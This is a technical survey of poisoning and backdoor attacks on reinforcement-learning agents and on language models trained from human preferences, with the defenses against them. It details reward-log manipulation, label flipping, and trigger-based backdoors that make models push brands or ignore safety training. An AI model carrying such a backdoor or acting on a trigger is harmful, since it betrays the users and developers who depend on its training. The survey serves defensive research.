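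An attacker could also make the bonus very large, but a developer can reject rewards outside the environment's normal range. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, found that earlier attacks fail under such limits. Their attack changes the agent's record of what it did. It finds actions that led to high returns, inserts the trigger into the observations that preceded them, and replaces the recorded actions with the one the attacker wants. The agent then learns that this action leads to high returns when the trigger is present, although a different action produced them. They report a 100% success rate in multiple environments with limited rewards, with little effect on the agent's normal performance.

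This attack needs extensive access. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) compares five earlier backdoor attacks and finds that all generally assume access to the training process. Four alter both observations and rewards, and the inception attack can also alter actions and uses knowledge of the transitions. A 100% success rate under these conditions doesn't measure what an outsider who can influence only a few rewards could achieve.

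The trigger also varies. *TooBadRL* (2025) distinguishes hand-designed triggers from triggers optimized with information about the agent. In BackdooRL, the fifth attack in the comparison, the trigger is a sequence of moves by an opponent in a two-player game. An adversary can therefore activate it by playing against the victim, without altering the victim's observations.

Recent attacks use other points of entry. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes a supply-chain attack from 2025 in which an adversary with limited access plants a backdoor through legitimate interactions with third-party agents or environment components. It also lists TrojanentRL and InfrectroRL, which *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* introduced. TrojanentRL manipulates the buffer that holds the agent's recent experience. InfrectroRL directly changes the parameters of a trained network and uses no data, so it isn't data poisoning,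 and checking the agent's training experience wouldn't reveal it.

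## Can a policy be taught through recorded data or human preferences?

An agent can also learn from a log of past experience without acting. For example, a company might train an ordering policy on last year's warehouse records. Liu and Shroff had studied attacks on such data for bandits, and *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) extended this work to agents with many states.

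### Changing the recorded rewards

Each record contains a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The victim estimates the transition probabilities from how often each next state occurred, and the reward for each action in each state from the average of the recorded rewards. It then computes the best policy for this estimated environment. The attacker has the whole log, knows how the victim makes its estimates, and changes only rewards. They solve

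$$\min_{r} \; \|r - r^0\|_\alpha \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(s) \ge Q(s,a) + \epsilon$$

for every state $s$ and every action $a$ other than the target action, where

$$Q(s,a) = \bar r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s,a,s')\, V(s')$$

Here $r^0$ denotes the original rewards and $r$ the altered ones. The term $\bar r(s,a)$ is the average of the altered rewards recorded for action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the value of $Q$ for the target action in $s$. The margin $\epsilon$ applies to the action values in each state, whereas Rakhsha and colleagues apply theirs to a policy's overall score.

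This problem is convex, although bilevel problems are hard in general. The victim's reward estimate is an average, so it depends linearly on the recorded rewards, and the estimated transition probabilities $\hat P$ don't depend on them. Finding a best policy normally involves a maximum over actions, but the attacker already knows which action must have the highest value, so they can replace the maximum with the target action's value. All the conditions are then linear, and standard software finds the smallest change to the rewards. A solution always exists, because the attacker can produce any action values they want by choosing suitable rewards.

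An example with one state and two actions shows what the attack does. The log has three records of a small order, with rewards of 5, 6 and 7, and one record of a large order, with a reward of 3. The averages are 6 and 3. The attacker wants the large order to come out ahead by 1, so they have to shift the difference between the averages by 4. The future is the same after either action, so discounting plays no role. The best attack depends on how the attacker measures the change:

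| What the attacker minimizes | Small-order rewards | Large-order reward | New averages | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of the sum of squares ($\alpha = 2$) | 4, 5, 6 | 6 | 5 and 6 | 3.46 |
| Sum of the changes ($\alpha = 1$) | 5, 6, 7 | 7 | 6 and 7 | 4 |
| Largest single change ($\alpha = \infty$) | 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 4 and 5 | 2 |

With $\alpha = 1$, the attacker changes a single record, because the large order's average is computed from only one reward. As with stored bandit data, actions with few records require the least change to the data to misrepresent.

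Ma and colleagues also bound the size of the best attack. Let $\Delta$ be the most that any target action has to catch up, including the margin (4 in the example), $T$ the number of records, and $m$ the smallest number of records for any action in any state. Then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\gamma)\,\Delta\, m^{1/\alpha} \;\le\; \|r - r^0\|_\alpha \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\gamma)\,\Delta\, T^{1/\alpha}$$

For $\alpha = 1$, the upper bound grows in proportion to the length of the log. The upper bound on the largest single change doesn't grow with the log, so a longer log may force the attacker to alter more records but not to alter each one by more. The bounds are loose. With $\gamma = 0.9$, they are 0.2 and 15.2 for the one-record attack, and the true value is 4.

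### Grid worlds and a vehicle

Ma and colleagues tested the attack on two grid worlds. In the first, the agent can reach its goal by a long path or by a shorter one through cells that each subtract 10 points, and the attacker wants it to take the shorter path. In the second, the agent should go to the nearer of two goals, and the attacker sends it to the farther one.

They also attacked a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller for machines such as vehicles. It assumes that the next state is a linear function of the current state $s$ and the control $a$, plus noise $w$, and that the loss (the negative of the reward) is quadratic:

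$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t + w_t, \qquad L(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{2} s^\top Q s + q^\top s + a^\top R a + c$$

$Q$ and $R$ are matrices here. The best control has the form $a = Ks + k$. The victim uses least squares to estimate $A$, $B$ and the loss from the log, then computes $K$ and $k$.

The attacker can't choose any policy they like, because the victim only learns policies that are optimal for some quadratic loss. So the attacker chooses a quadratic loss, such as one for a different destination, and computes the optimal control $K^\dagger$ and $k^\dagger$ for it. They then find the smallest change to the rewards that makes the victim learn this control.

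That problem is harder than the tabular one because the victim fits the loss under the constraints that $Q$ has no negative eigenvalues and those of $R$ exceed a small positive number. Ma and colleagues remove these constraints from the victim's fit and impose them on the attacker's problem instead. This stricter requirement may rule out the smallest attack, but it makes the problem convex, since the equations that link the loss to the control become linear once $K^\dagger$ and $k^\dagger$ are fixed.

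In the experiment, a simulated vehicle moved at random for 400 steps. A controller learned from the clean log steers it to the point (0, 0). After the attack, the learned controller matched the target and steered it close to (0, 1). The table compares the changes with the size of the original rewards, first by the square root of the sum of squares and then by the sum of absolute values:

| Task | Change, $\alpha = 2$ | Original rewards | Change, $\alpha = 1$ | Original rewards | Rewards altered with $\alpha = 1$ |
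|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a costly path | 2.64 | 21.61 | 3.27 | 105 | 1 |
| Grid with two goals | 0.38 | 11.09 | 1.05 | 121 | 12 of 124 |
| Vehicle | 0.73 | 112.94 | 5.44 | 2,089 | 10 of 400 |

In the costly-path grid, the attack changes only the reward for the action "go up" at the goal. An agent normally earns nothing after it arrives, but this change lets it collect 3.27 points repeatedly, so it hurries to the goal despite incurring two 10-point penalties on the way.

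Ma and colleagues call these changes small because the original rewards are so much larger. That comparison can mislead, because adding 100 to every reward in the log would make the attack look tiny without changing it or the best policy. Whether someone notices the changes depends more on what rewards they expect. In the costly-path grid, a developer who knew that the agent earns nothing after arrival would find the altered record at once.

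### Learning from comparisons

For many tasks, such as answering questions in a chat, nobody can write down a good reward function. Developers instead show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to these choices. It usually assumes that a person prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ with probability

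$$\sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

An answer with a reward 1 point higher thus wins 73% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from a reference policy $\mu$, usually the model before this stage.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy $\pi$ on the comparisons directly. For each prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y$ and rejected answer $y'$, it lowers the loss

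$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\mu(y' \mid x)}\right)$$

Training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the reference policy. The constant $\beta$ serves the same purpose as the penalty that keeps an RLHF policy near $\mu$. In either method, an attacker who controls some of the comparisons influences which answers the model learns to give.

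### How many comparisons must an attacker add?

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) proves bounds on the number of comparisons an attacker has to add to $\bar n$ clean ones to bring the learned policy within a small distance of a target policy. The bounds cover rewards that are linear in fixed features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, up to normalization. They apply to an attacker who knows the environment and the clean data and can find two answers whose features differ by any chosen vector. For text, the attacker would have to write answers whose representations inside the model differ by that vector.

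If nothing ties an RLHF policy to a reference, the problem reduces to environment poisoning, and Nika and colleagues reuse the result by Rakhsha and colleagues that the target needs to beat only its neighbors. With a reference policy, and for tasks that end after one answer, RLHF has an upper bound and DPO a lower bound:

$$n_{\text{RLHF}} \le \left\lceil\frac{\lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2 + 2\bar n\,\|\omega^\dagger\|}{0.278}\right\rceil, \qquad n_{\text{DPO}} \ge 2\left\lceil\frac{\lambda\,\big(\|\theta^\dagger - \theta_\mu\| - \sqrt{\epsilon'}\big)^2}{2 \times 0.278}\right\rceil - \bar n$$

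Here $\omega^\dagger$ denotes the parameters of a reward for which the target policy is best, and $\theta^\dagger$ and $\theta_\mu$ denote the parameters of the target and reference policies. The strength of the penalty on large parameters is $\lambda$, and the attacker's tolerance is $\epsilon'$. The constant 0.278 is the maximum of $x/(1+e^x)$, which limits how much one added comparison can contribute.

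Suppose $\lambda = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$, the distance between target and reference is 10, and the tolerance is negligible. If the reward model and the policy use the same features, $\|\omega^\dagger\|$ is $\beta$ times that distance, or 5. The bounds are then:

| Clean comparisons | Enough to poison RLHF | Needed to poison DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | At least 360 |
| 100 | About 3,700 | At least 260 |
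| 1,000 | About 36,000 | No bound |

Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible to poisoning than RLHF as the target moves away from the reference policy. They acknowledge that this requires a distant target or a small clean dataset, and consider distant targets common in practice. The example supports their conclusion only when there is no clean data. With 100 clean comparisons, the two bounds no longer rule out that DPO is easier to poison, and with 1,000 the lower bound is vacuous.

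Even the factor of four in the top row is weak evidence of a difference between the methods. With shared features, RLHF and DPO fit the same model to the same comparisons, but the same $\lambda$ penalizes DPO's implied reward $1/\beta^2$ times as strongly, which is four times here. A developer could get the same protection in RLHF by raising its penalty.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) cites these results as showing that the attacker must add data in proportion to the size of the original dataset. The theorems show only that this much is enough. The lower bound gets weaker as the clean dataset grows, so a much smaller attack may exist.

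### Flipping labels instead

A dishonest annotator can't add comparisons but can mislabel the ones they receive. Yang and colleagues study this attacker for DPO with the same simple type of policy. Flipping one label shifts the gradient of the training loss by a vector that doesn't depend on the current parameters. This is because each comparison's contribution to the gradient is its feature difference times a weight, and the weights for the true and flipped labels always add up to $\beta$.

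The attacker therefore needs a set of label flips whose vectors together make the gradient exactly zero at the target policy. Deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard. Each flip contributes a vector of length at most $2\beta$, so if the clean gradient at the target has length $G$, the attack needs at least $G/(2\beta)$ flips. For example, it needs at least 100 flips when $G = 20$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

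*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar problem convex by letting the attacker change the probability of each label by any fraction. This is realistic only if many people label each pair. The attacker aims to produce a particular linear reward model on fixed features, which imposes one condition per feature. With 100 features and 10,000 comparisons, the attacker can adjust 10,000 label probabilities to meet 100 conditions, and can choose the combination with the smallest total change. The same method can reduce the number of flips in an existing attack while preserving its effect. The reduction is largest when there are few features relative to the amount of data.

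### Experiments on language models

None of these theorems covers a language model that trains all its layers, because its features change during training. Attackers in experiments have also had an easier task. Making a chatbot praise one brand, for example, doesn't require dictating its whole policy, so a small share of poisoned data may be enough even where the proven bounds are many times the size of the clean dataset.

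Research on this began in 2023. The attack in *RLHFPoison* (2023) flips selected labels to favor longer answers, and the trained model then writes longer ones. Rando and Tramèr paired a trigger word with harmful answers, which made the model more likely to ignore its safety training when the word appeared.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a chosen company, group or organization in a positive or negative light, without a trigger. They added 3,500 comparisons (1%) to a dataset of 349,000 taken from Reddit votes, and 2,000 (4.6%) to a dataset of 44,000 about helpfulness. Most of the added pairs ranked an answer with the desired mention above an ordinary rejected answer. The others trained the reward model to penalize mentions with the opposite sentiment.

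The victim model had 11 billion parameters. It first trained on preferred answers, including the poisoned ones. In each of three further rounds, it generated 32 answers per prompt and trained on the one the poisoned reward model scored highest.

The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of target, sentiment and dataset. Success meant that the share of desired mentions rose over the rounds and ended at 10% or more. Positive mentions were easier to produce, and in 10 of 12 cases they appeared in at least 95% of answers. Five of the negative attacks ended at 3% or less.

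The reward model's accuracy on clean comparisons stayed at about 72%, so the usual test of a reward model would not reveal the attack. But a chatbot that mentions Coca-Cola in nearly every answer would be easy to notice, and Baumgärtner and colleagues call such results over-aggressive. The attack also depended on poisoning both stages of training. When the researchers used a clean reward model to choose among the poisoned model's answers, it rarely picked one with the mention the attacker wanted unless most of the answers had it. They therefore recommend taking the data for the two stages from different sources.

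*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compared 22 models in eight scenarios. According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), the attacks either insert specific content, such as a brand name, or make answers worse in one respect, such as helpfulness, when a trigger is present. Fu and colleagues found a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned data and the attack's effect. Larger models were not consistently more resistant, and some of the effect carried over to triggers absent from the poisoned data.

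More recent experiments mostly attack DPO. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), the attacker makes imperceptible changes to the images in preference data for models that process images and text. Poisoning 2% of the data was enough for high success rates on four models, which still behaved correctly on unaltered images. Model size again gave no consistent protection. A 2-billion-parameter model was easier to attack on one task, and a related 8-billion-parameter model was easier to attack on another.

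Text models learned less from a larger share of poison in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), which used 10% of the comparisons to teach two models to express a negative view of AI whenever the topic came up. The models did this more often after the poisoned training than before. But a model can learn to rank the attacker's answer above another and still seldom write it, and the preference carried over only partly to the answers the two models wrote for new prompts.

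Clean preference data doesn't reliably undo earlier poisoning. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes an attack that poisons the worked reasoning in a model's fine-tuning data. Training the poisoned model with DPO on 10,000 clean comparisons of mathematical reasoning lowered the attack's success rate, but the rate stayed above 50% and the model's benchmark scores also fell.

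## Can a reinforcement-learning agent withstand poisoned feedback?

An agent has no trusted copy of its rewards to compare with the ones it receives, so every defense has to assume something about the attacker. Researchers have tried to help agents do well under the true rewards when they see only poisoned ones, learn well as long as the attacker corrupts only a limited part of their experience, or repair their policies after an attack.

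### Working backward from the smallest attack

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, exploit the attacker's wish to change as little as possible. Their attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards, measured by the square root of the sum of squares, that gives the target policy $\pi_\dagger$ its margin $\epsilon$. The defender knows the transitions and the poisoned rewards $\hat R$. They also know the target policy, because it is the best policy under $\hat R$. They then look for the policy with the best worst case:

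$$\max_\pi \min_R \; \rho(\pi; R) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat R = \text{Attack}(R, \pi_\dagger, \epsilon)$$

Here $\rho(\pi; R)$ is the score of policy $\pi$ under rewards $R$. The minimum is over all true rewards that the attack would have turned into $\hat R$.

The smallest attack stops as soon as it reaches the margin. A neighbor of the target policy that trails by more than $\epsilon$ therefore gave the attacker nothing to do, and only neighbors that trail by exactly $\epsilon$ are suspicious. Let $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of steps on which an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. The possible true rewards are then

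$$R = \hat R + \sum_{n} \alpha_n\,\big(\psi^{n} - \psi^{\pi_\dagger}\big), \qquad \alpha_n \ge 0$$

where the sum runs over the suspicious neighbors $n$. The defender doesn't know the $\alpha_n$, which can be arbitrarily large, so they consider only policies whose score cannot fall as any $\alpha_n$ grows. Among these, they choose the one with the highest poisoned score, which is a linear program. Banihashem and colleagues prove that this policy's true score is never lower than its poisoned score. The target policy has no such guarantee, and its true score can be arbitrarily low.

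The calculation also works for average rewards, as in the two-state world where the attacker wants the agent to switch in A and stay in B. With a margin of 0.1, the smallest attack changes the rewards as follows:

| | Stay in A | Switch in A | Stay in B | Switch in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Poisoned reward | 0.45 | 1.06 | 0.55 | −0.06 |

The target policy now scores 0.6 and both neighbors 0.5. The best defense is to choose between "stay" and "switch" at random, which scores 0.5 under the poisoned rewards and under every possible set of true rewards. That is much better than the 0.1 the target policy scores under the true rewards, but well below the original best policy's 0.9. The defender can't know that the original best policy would do so well, because that policy could score as low as 0.4 under other possible true rewards.

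On the four-state chain from the attack experiments, the target policy had a true score of −0.42, the defense 0.03 and the best policy 0.34. (The paper's caption appears to swap the target policy's true and poisoned scores.) But the defense isn't guaranteed to beat the target policy. Banihashem and colleagues prove a bound on its losses relative to the target policy's under an additional condition, and show that without this condition, for some true rewards, the agent would have done better following the target policy.

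### Misjudging the margin

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's margin can use an upper limit $\epsilon_D$ on it instead. If this limit is high enough, the defense is the same as with a known margin, because the defender can infer the margin from the smallest gap between the target policy and a neighboring policy. If the limit is too low, the defender finds nothing suspicious and follows the target policy.

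Setting a very high limit isn't safe either. In the unpoisoned two-state world, the best policy leads both neighbors by 0.4. An agent with a limit of 0.4 or more would wrongly suspect an attack, act at random and earn 0.5 instead of 0.9. A limit of 0.3 would avoid this mistake, but an attacker who knew the limit could use a margin of 0.31. That attack would have to change the rewards by only 42% more than one with a margin of 0.1, and the agent would do what the attacker wanted.

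The defense also depends on the attacker changing the rewards no more than necessary. If the attacker lowers the reward for staying in A slightly too much, that neighbor trails by more than the smallest gap, and the defender no longer suspects it. The resulting policy has a poisoned score of 0.54 but a true score of 0.35, which breaks the guarantee. Random noise had a similar effect in the experiments. Noise added to the rewards after the attack did more harm than noise added before it, because the defender could no longer identify all the suspicious neighbors.

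### Learning despite limited corruption

Corruption-robust learning makes no assumption about what the attacker wants and only limits how much they can corrupt. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, study an agent that acts in episodes of $H$ steps, for $T$ steps in total. An adversary chooses the rewards and transitions in $C$ of these episodes, and the agent knows neither which ones nor how many. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the agent's regret is at most

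$$(C+1)\cdot\tilde O\big(\sqrt{SAT} + AS(C+S)\big)\cdot \mathrm{poly}(H)$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms, and $\mathrm{poly}(H)$ is some power of the episode length. For a fixed $C$, regret grows with $\sqrt{T}$, as it would without corruption.

Ordinary learners don't have this property because they explore mostly at the beginning. If the adversary corrupts the early episodes, the agent wrongly concludes that a good action is bad and rarely tries it again. Lykouris and colleagues run several learners in parallel, each more tolerant of corruption than the last. The more tolerant learners correct the mistakes of the less tolerant ones, which find good actions quickly.

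The regret bound multiplies $\sqrt{T}$ by $C$, so it becomes meaningless once $C$ reaches about $\sqrt{T}$, or 1,000 corrupted episodes in a million steps. Later bounds add the two terms instead. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) cites a 2024 result of order $\sqrt{T} + C$ that allows corrupted transitions. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) proves a bound of order $U + \sqrt{UC}$ plus a smaller term. $U$ grows only with $\log^2 T$, but it is large if the best action is only slightly better than the others. Bounds of this form usually count the losses the agent observes, including any corruption, so its regret under the true rewards could be larger by an amount of order $C$.

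For linear bandits, where an action's mean reward is a linear function of $d$ features, the best possible regret rate is now known up to logarithmic factors. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) gives an algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{dT\log K} + dC$ for $K$ actions and $T$ rounds, where $C$ is the total change to the observed rewards. No algorithm can avoid the $dC$ term. The adversary sees each action before deciding whether to corrupt its reward, so it can exploit rarely chosen actions. A standard learner divides each reward by the probability of the action, so a change of 1 to the reward of an action it chooses 1% of the time becomes a change of 100.

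### Why some loss is unavoidable

Suppose visitors click on article 1 in 50% of visits and on article 2 in either 49% or 51%. An attacker who can alter 2% of visits can make the 49% case look exactly like the 51% case. The learner then cannot determine which article is better, however much data it collects, so in one of the two cases it loses about 0.01 clicks per visit.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, use the same idea to prove a lower bound for agents with many states. Their attacker watches each step and may replace the reward and next state with anything, in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the episodes. For every algorithm there is an environment in which, with a probability of at least 1/4, the agent fails to find a policy within

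$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

of the best one, even with unlimited data. Rewards average between 0 and 1, so the most a policy can lose is $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the unavoidable loss is half of $\varepsilon$ times this maximum.

Zhang and colleagues then ask how close an algorithm can get to the lower bound. Natural policy gradient, a standard method that adjusts the policy step by step toward higher rewards, already has some robustness if the false rewards also lie between 0 and 1, with a loss of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. If false rewards can be arbitrarily large, a version that filters its data with SEVER achieves a loss of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these factors are 0.1 and 0.32, compared with 0.01 in the lower bound.

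The other factors in the bounds are much larger. For an environment with a finite list of states, the full bound for natural policy gradient is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{|A|\,\kappa\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^5}}$$

where $\kappa$ measures how well the agent's starting points cover the situations that the best policy encounters, and can be as low as 1. This is smaller than the maximum possible loss only if $\varepsilon < (1-\gamma)^3/(|A|\kappa)$. With two actions, $\kappa = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the attacker may corrupt at most 0.05% of episodes, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ only one in two million, even before counting the hidden constants.

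The experiments went much better than this. Zhang and colleagues tested a neural-network version on six simulated robots while corrupting 1% of the episodes. The attack reversed the rewards and multiplied them by up to 64. At 64, an unprotected agent failed completely, while the filtered agent did as well as an unprotected agent that was not attacked. At a factor of 100, the unprotected agent learned to make a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah run backward. However, the attacker could tune only the size of the false rewards, and larger ones were easier for the filter to find. An attack designed to evade the filter might do better, as such attacks did against classifiers.

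### Certified policies from recorded data

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies partition and vote to agents that learn from a log. It divides the log by trajectory (a recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards), trains a policy on each part, and has the policies vote on each action. As with classifiers, the vote margin determines how many added or removed trajectories a decision is certain to withstand.

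This certificate covers one decision in one state, but a single bad decision can lead the agent into states it would otherwise never have visited. Wu and colleagues therefore also certify a minimum total reward. For a given number of poisoned trajectories, the algorithm:

1. Lists the actions that the attacker could cause in the starting state.
2. Follows each of these actions to the next state and repeats the calculation there, which builds a tree of possible episodes.
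3. Adds up the rewards along every branch and takes the lowest total as the guarantee.

If the first decision withstands ten poisoned trajectories and the second only three, an attacker who poisons five can change only the second. The guaranteed reward is then the lowest that can follow from the second decision. The search requires a deterministic environment, and the tree can become very large. The guarantee is also pessimistic, like the certificates for classifiers, because it allows the attacker a different poisoned log for each state.

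Votes are often closest in the states where a mistake matters most, such as when the ball is about to reach the paddle in the game Pong. Two variants of COPA therefore add up the votes from several recent states. This gave stronger certificates in the game Freeway, where the right action rarely changes from one moment to the next. In Breakout and a highway-driving task, voting on the current state alone was often better.

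### Deep agents and preference data

Recent tests of deep agents trained on corrupted logs provide no comparable guarantees. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, report that even algorithms designed for robustness fail when the corruption affects observations or several parts of the data at once. They changed the training method to favor parameters for which small changes hardly raise the loss, which consistently improved results under random and adversarial corruption. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) tests agents trained on logs in which 20–40% of the actions were random. At 40%, its method performed best of the methods compared in both tasks, but random actions are much less harmful than actions chosen by an attacker.

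Most work on robust preference learning addresses random errors. According to *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), existing methods either assume a particular kind of noise or prepare for the worst case among similar data distributions. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) presents what it describes as the first DPO methods designed for deliberate label flips. One removes the $K$ comparisons with the greatest impact on training, and the other keeps them but gives them less weight. The developer has to choose $K$ without knowing how many labels the attacker flipped. The first method could also remove genuine comparisons on rare topics if they have a high impact on training.

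### Repairing a poisoned policy

Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2023), in *Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning*, accept that an attack may succeed and try to undo the damage before the agent goes into service. Their attacker changes physical properties of the training environment, such as the friction of a surface. The defense links several agents, for example a city's autonomous vehicles, through a central server:

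1. During training, the server learns a model of how the environment responds to actions. It optimizes the model so that a little new data is enough to adapt it to any environment of the same type.
2. Before deployment, a poisoned agent downloads the model, acts in the real environment for a few episodes and adapts the model to what it observes.
3. The agent uses the adapted model to simulate further experience and corrects its policy.

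In a hilly grid world with ten agents, two real episodes were enough to restore a poisoned policy's performance. The method still worked when the attacker had poisoned all ten training environments, though slightly less well. Averaging the agents' models worked with one poisoned agent, got somewhat worse with five and failed with ten.

In the second task, the agent balanced a pole on a cart. It trained with a pole of length 0.5 and then had to balance poles of lengths between 0.1 and 0.9. The repaired policies scored close to the maximum of 500. For one type of agent, a repair based only on its own model was worse than no repair.

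Xu and colleagues changed the pole's length only once, before training, so the test shows adaptation to a new environment more than resistance to an attacker. They also assume that the server is secure and that the agent knows the true rewards, so the method doesn't help against reward poisoning. An attacker who could falsify the few real episodes would probably defeat the method too.

### What the guarantees tolerate and what the attacks spend

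The attack that lowers only non-target rewards seems to need few changes, because it alters a reward only when the agent deviates from the target policy. But Lykouris and colleagues require the adversary to fix the rewards for all actions before an episode begins, so by their measure this attack corrupts every episode. $C$, the number of corrupted episodes, then equals the total number of episodes, and the regret bound gives no useful guarantee. The bound protects against an attacker who can interfere only occasionally, such as a fraudster with a few fake clicks, but not against one who can alter the agent's feedback in every episode.

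Zhang and colleagues count only episodes in which the attacker changes something, which is closer to the measure of cost used for the attacks. In the two-state world, an agent whose regret grows with $\sqrt{T}$ deviates up to 10,000 times in a million steps and up to 100,000 times in 100 million. With episodes of 100 steps, the attacker might have to act in every episode of the shorter run but in at most 10% of the longer one. The share keeps falling because the agent stops exploring. The agent in the theorem begins its episodes from varied states and actions throughout training, so it keeps trying non-target actions and the attacker has to keep corrupting a fixed share of episodes. In exchange for this protection, the agent gives up some of the reward that a quick learner would collect.

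Di and Gu's bound applies to an attacker who sees each action before poisoning the feedback. Liu and Shroff found that no bandit algorithm can be both good and robust in this case. The results are compatible because Di and Gu's learner knows the attacker's budget in advance. If the attacker exceeds that budget, the guarantee no longer holds.

Limits on individual rewards can also help. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives a threshold for how much an attacker must be able to change the reward at each step, below which an attack is impossible. Mohammadi and colleagues note that reward poisoning may be infeasible when rewards are bounded.

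The attacks by Ma and colleagues needed to alter only one recorded reward in one log and 10 of 400 in another. COPA counts the trajectories an attacker alters, regardless of how many rewards change in each. But a developer with a single long trajectory can't divide it among the policies, and the method doesn't cover continuous controls like those of the vehicle in Ma and colleagues' work. Even with many trajectories and a unanimous vote, 50 policies can withstand at most 25 added or removed trajectories, or 12 altered ones.
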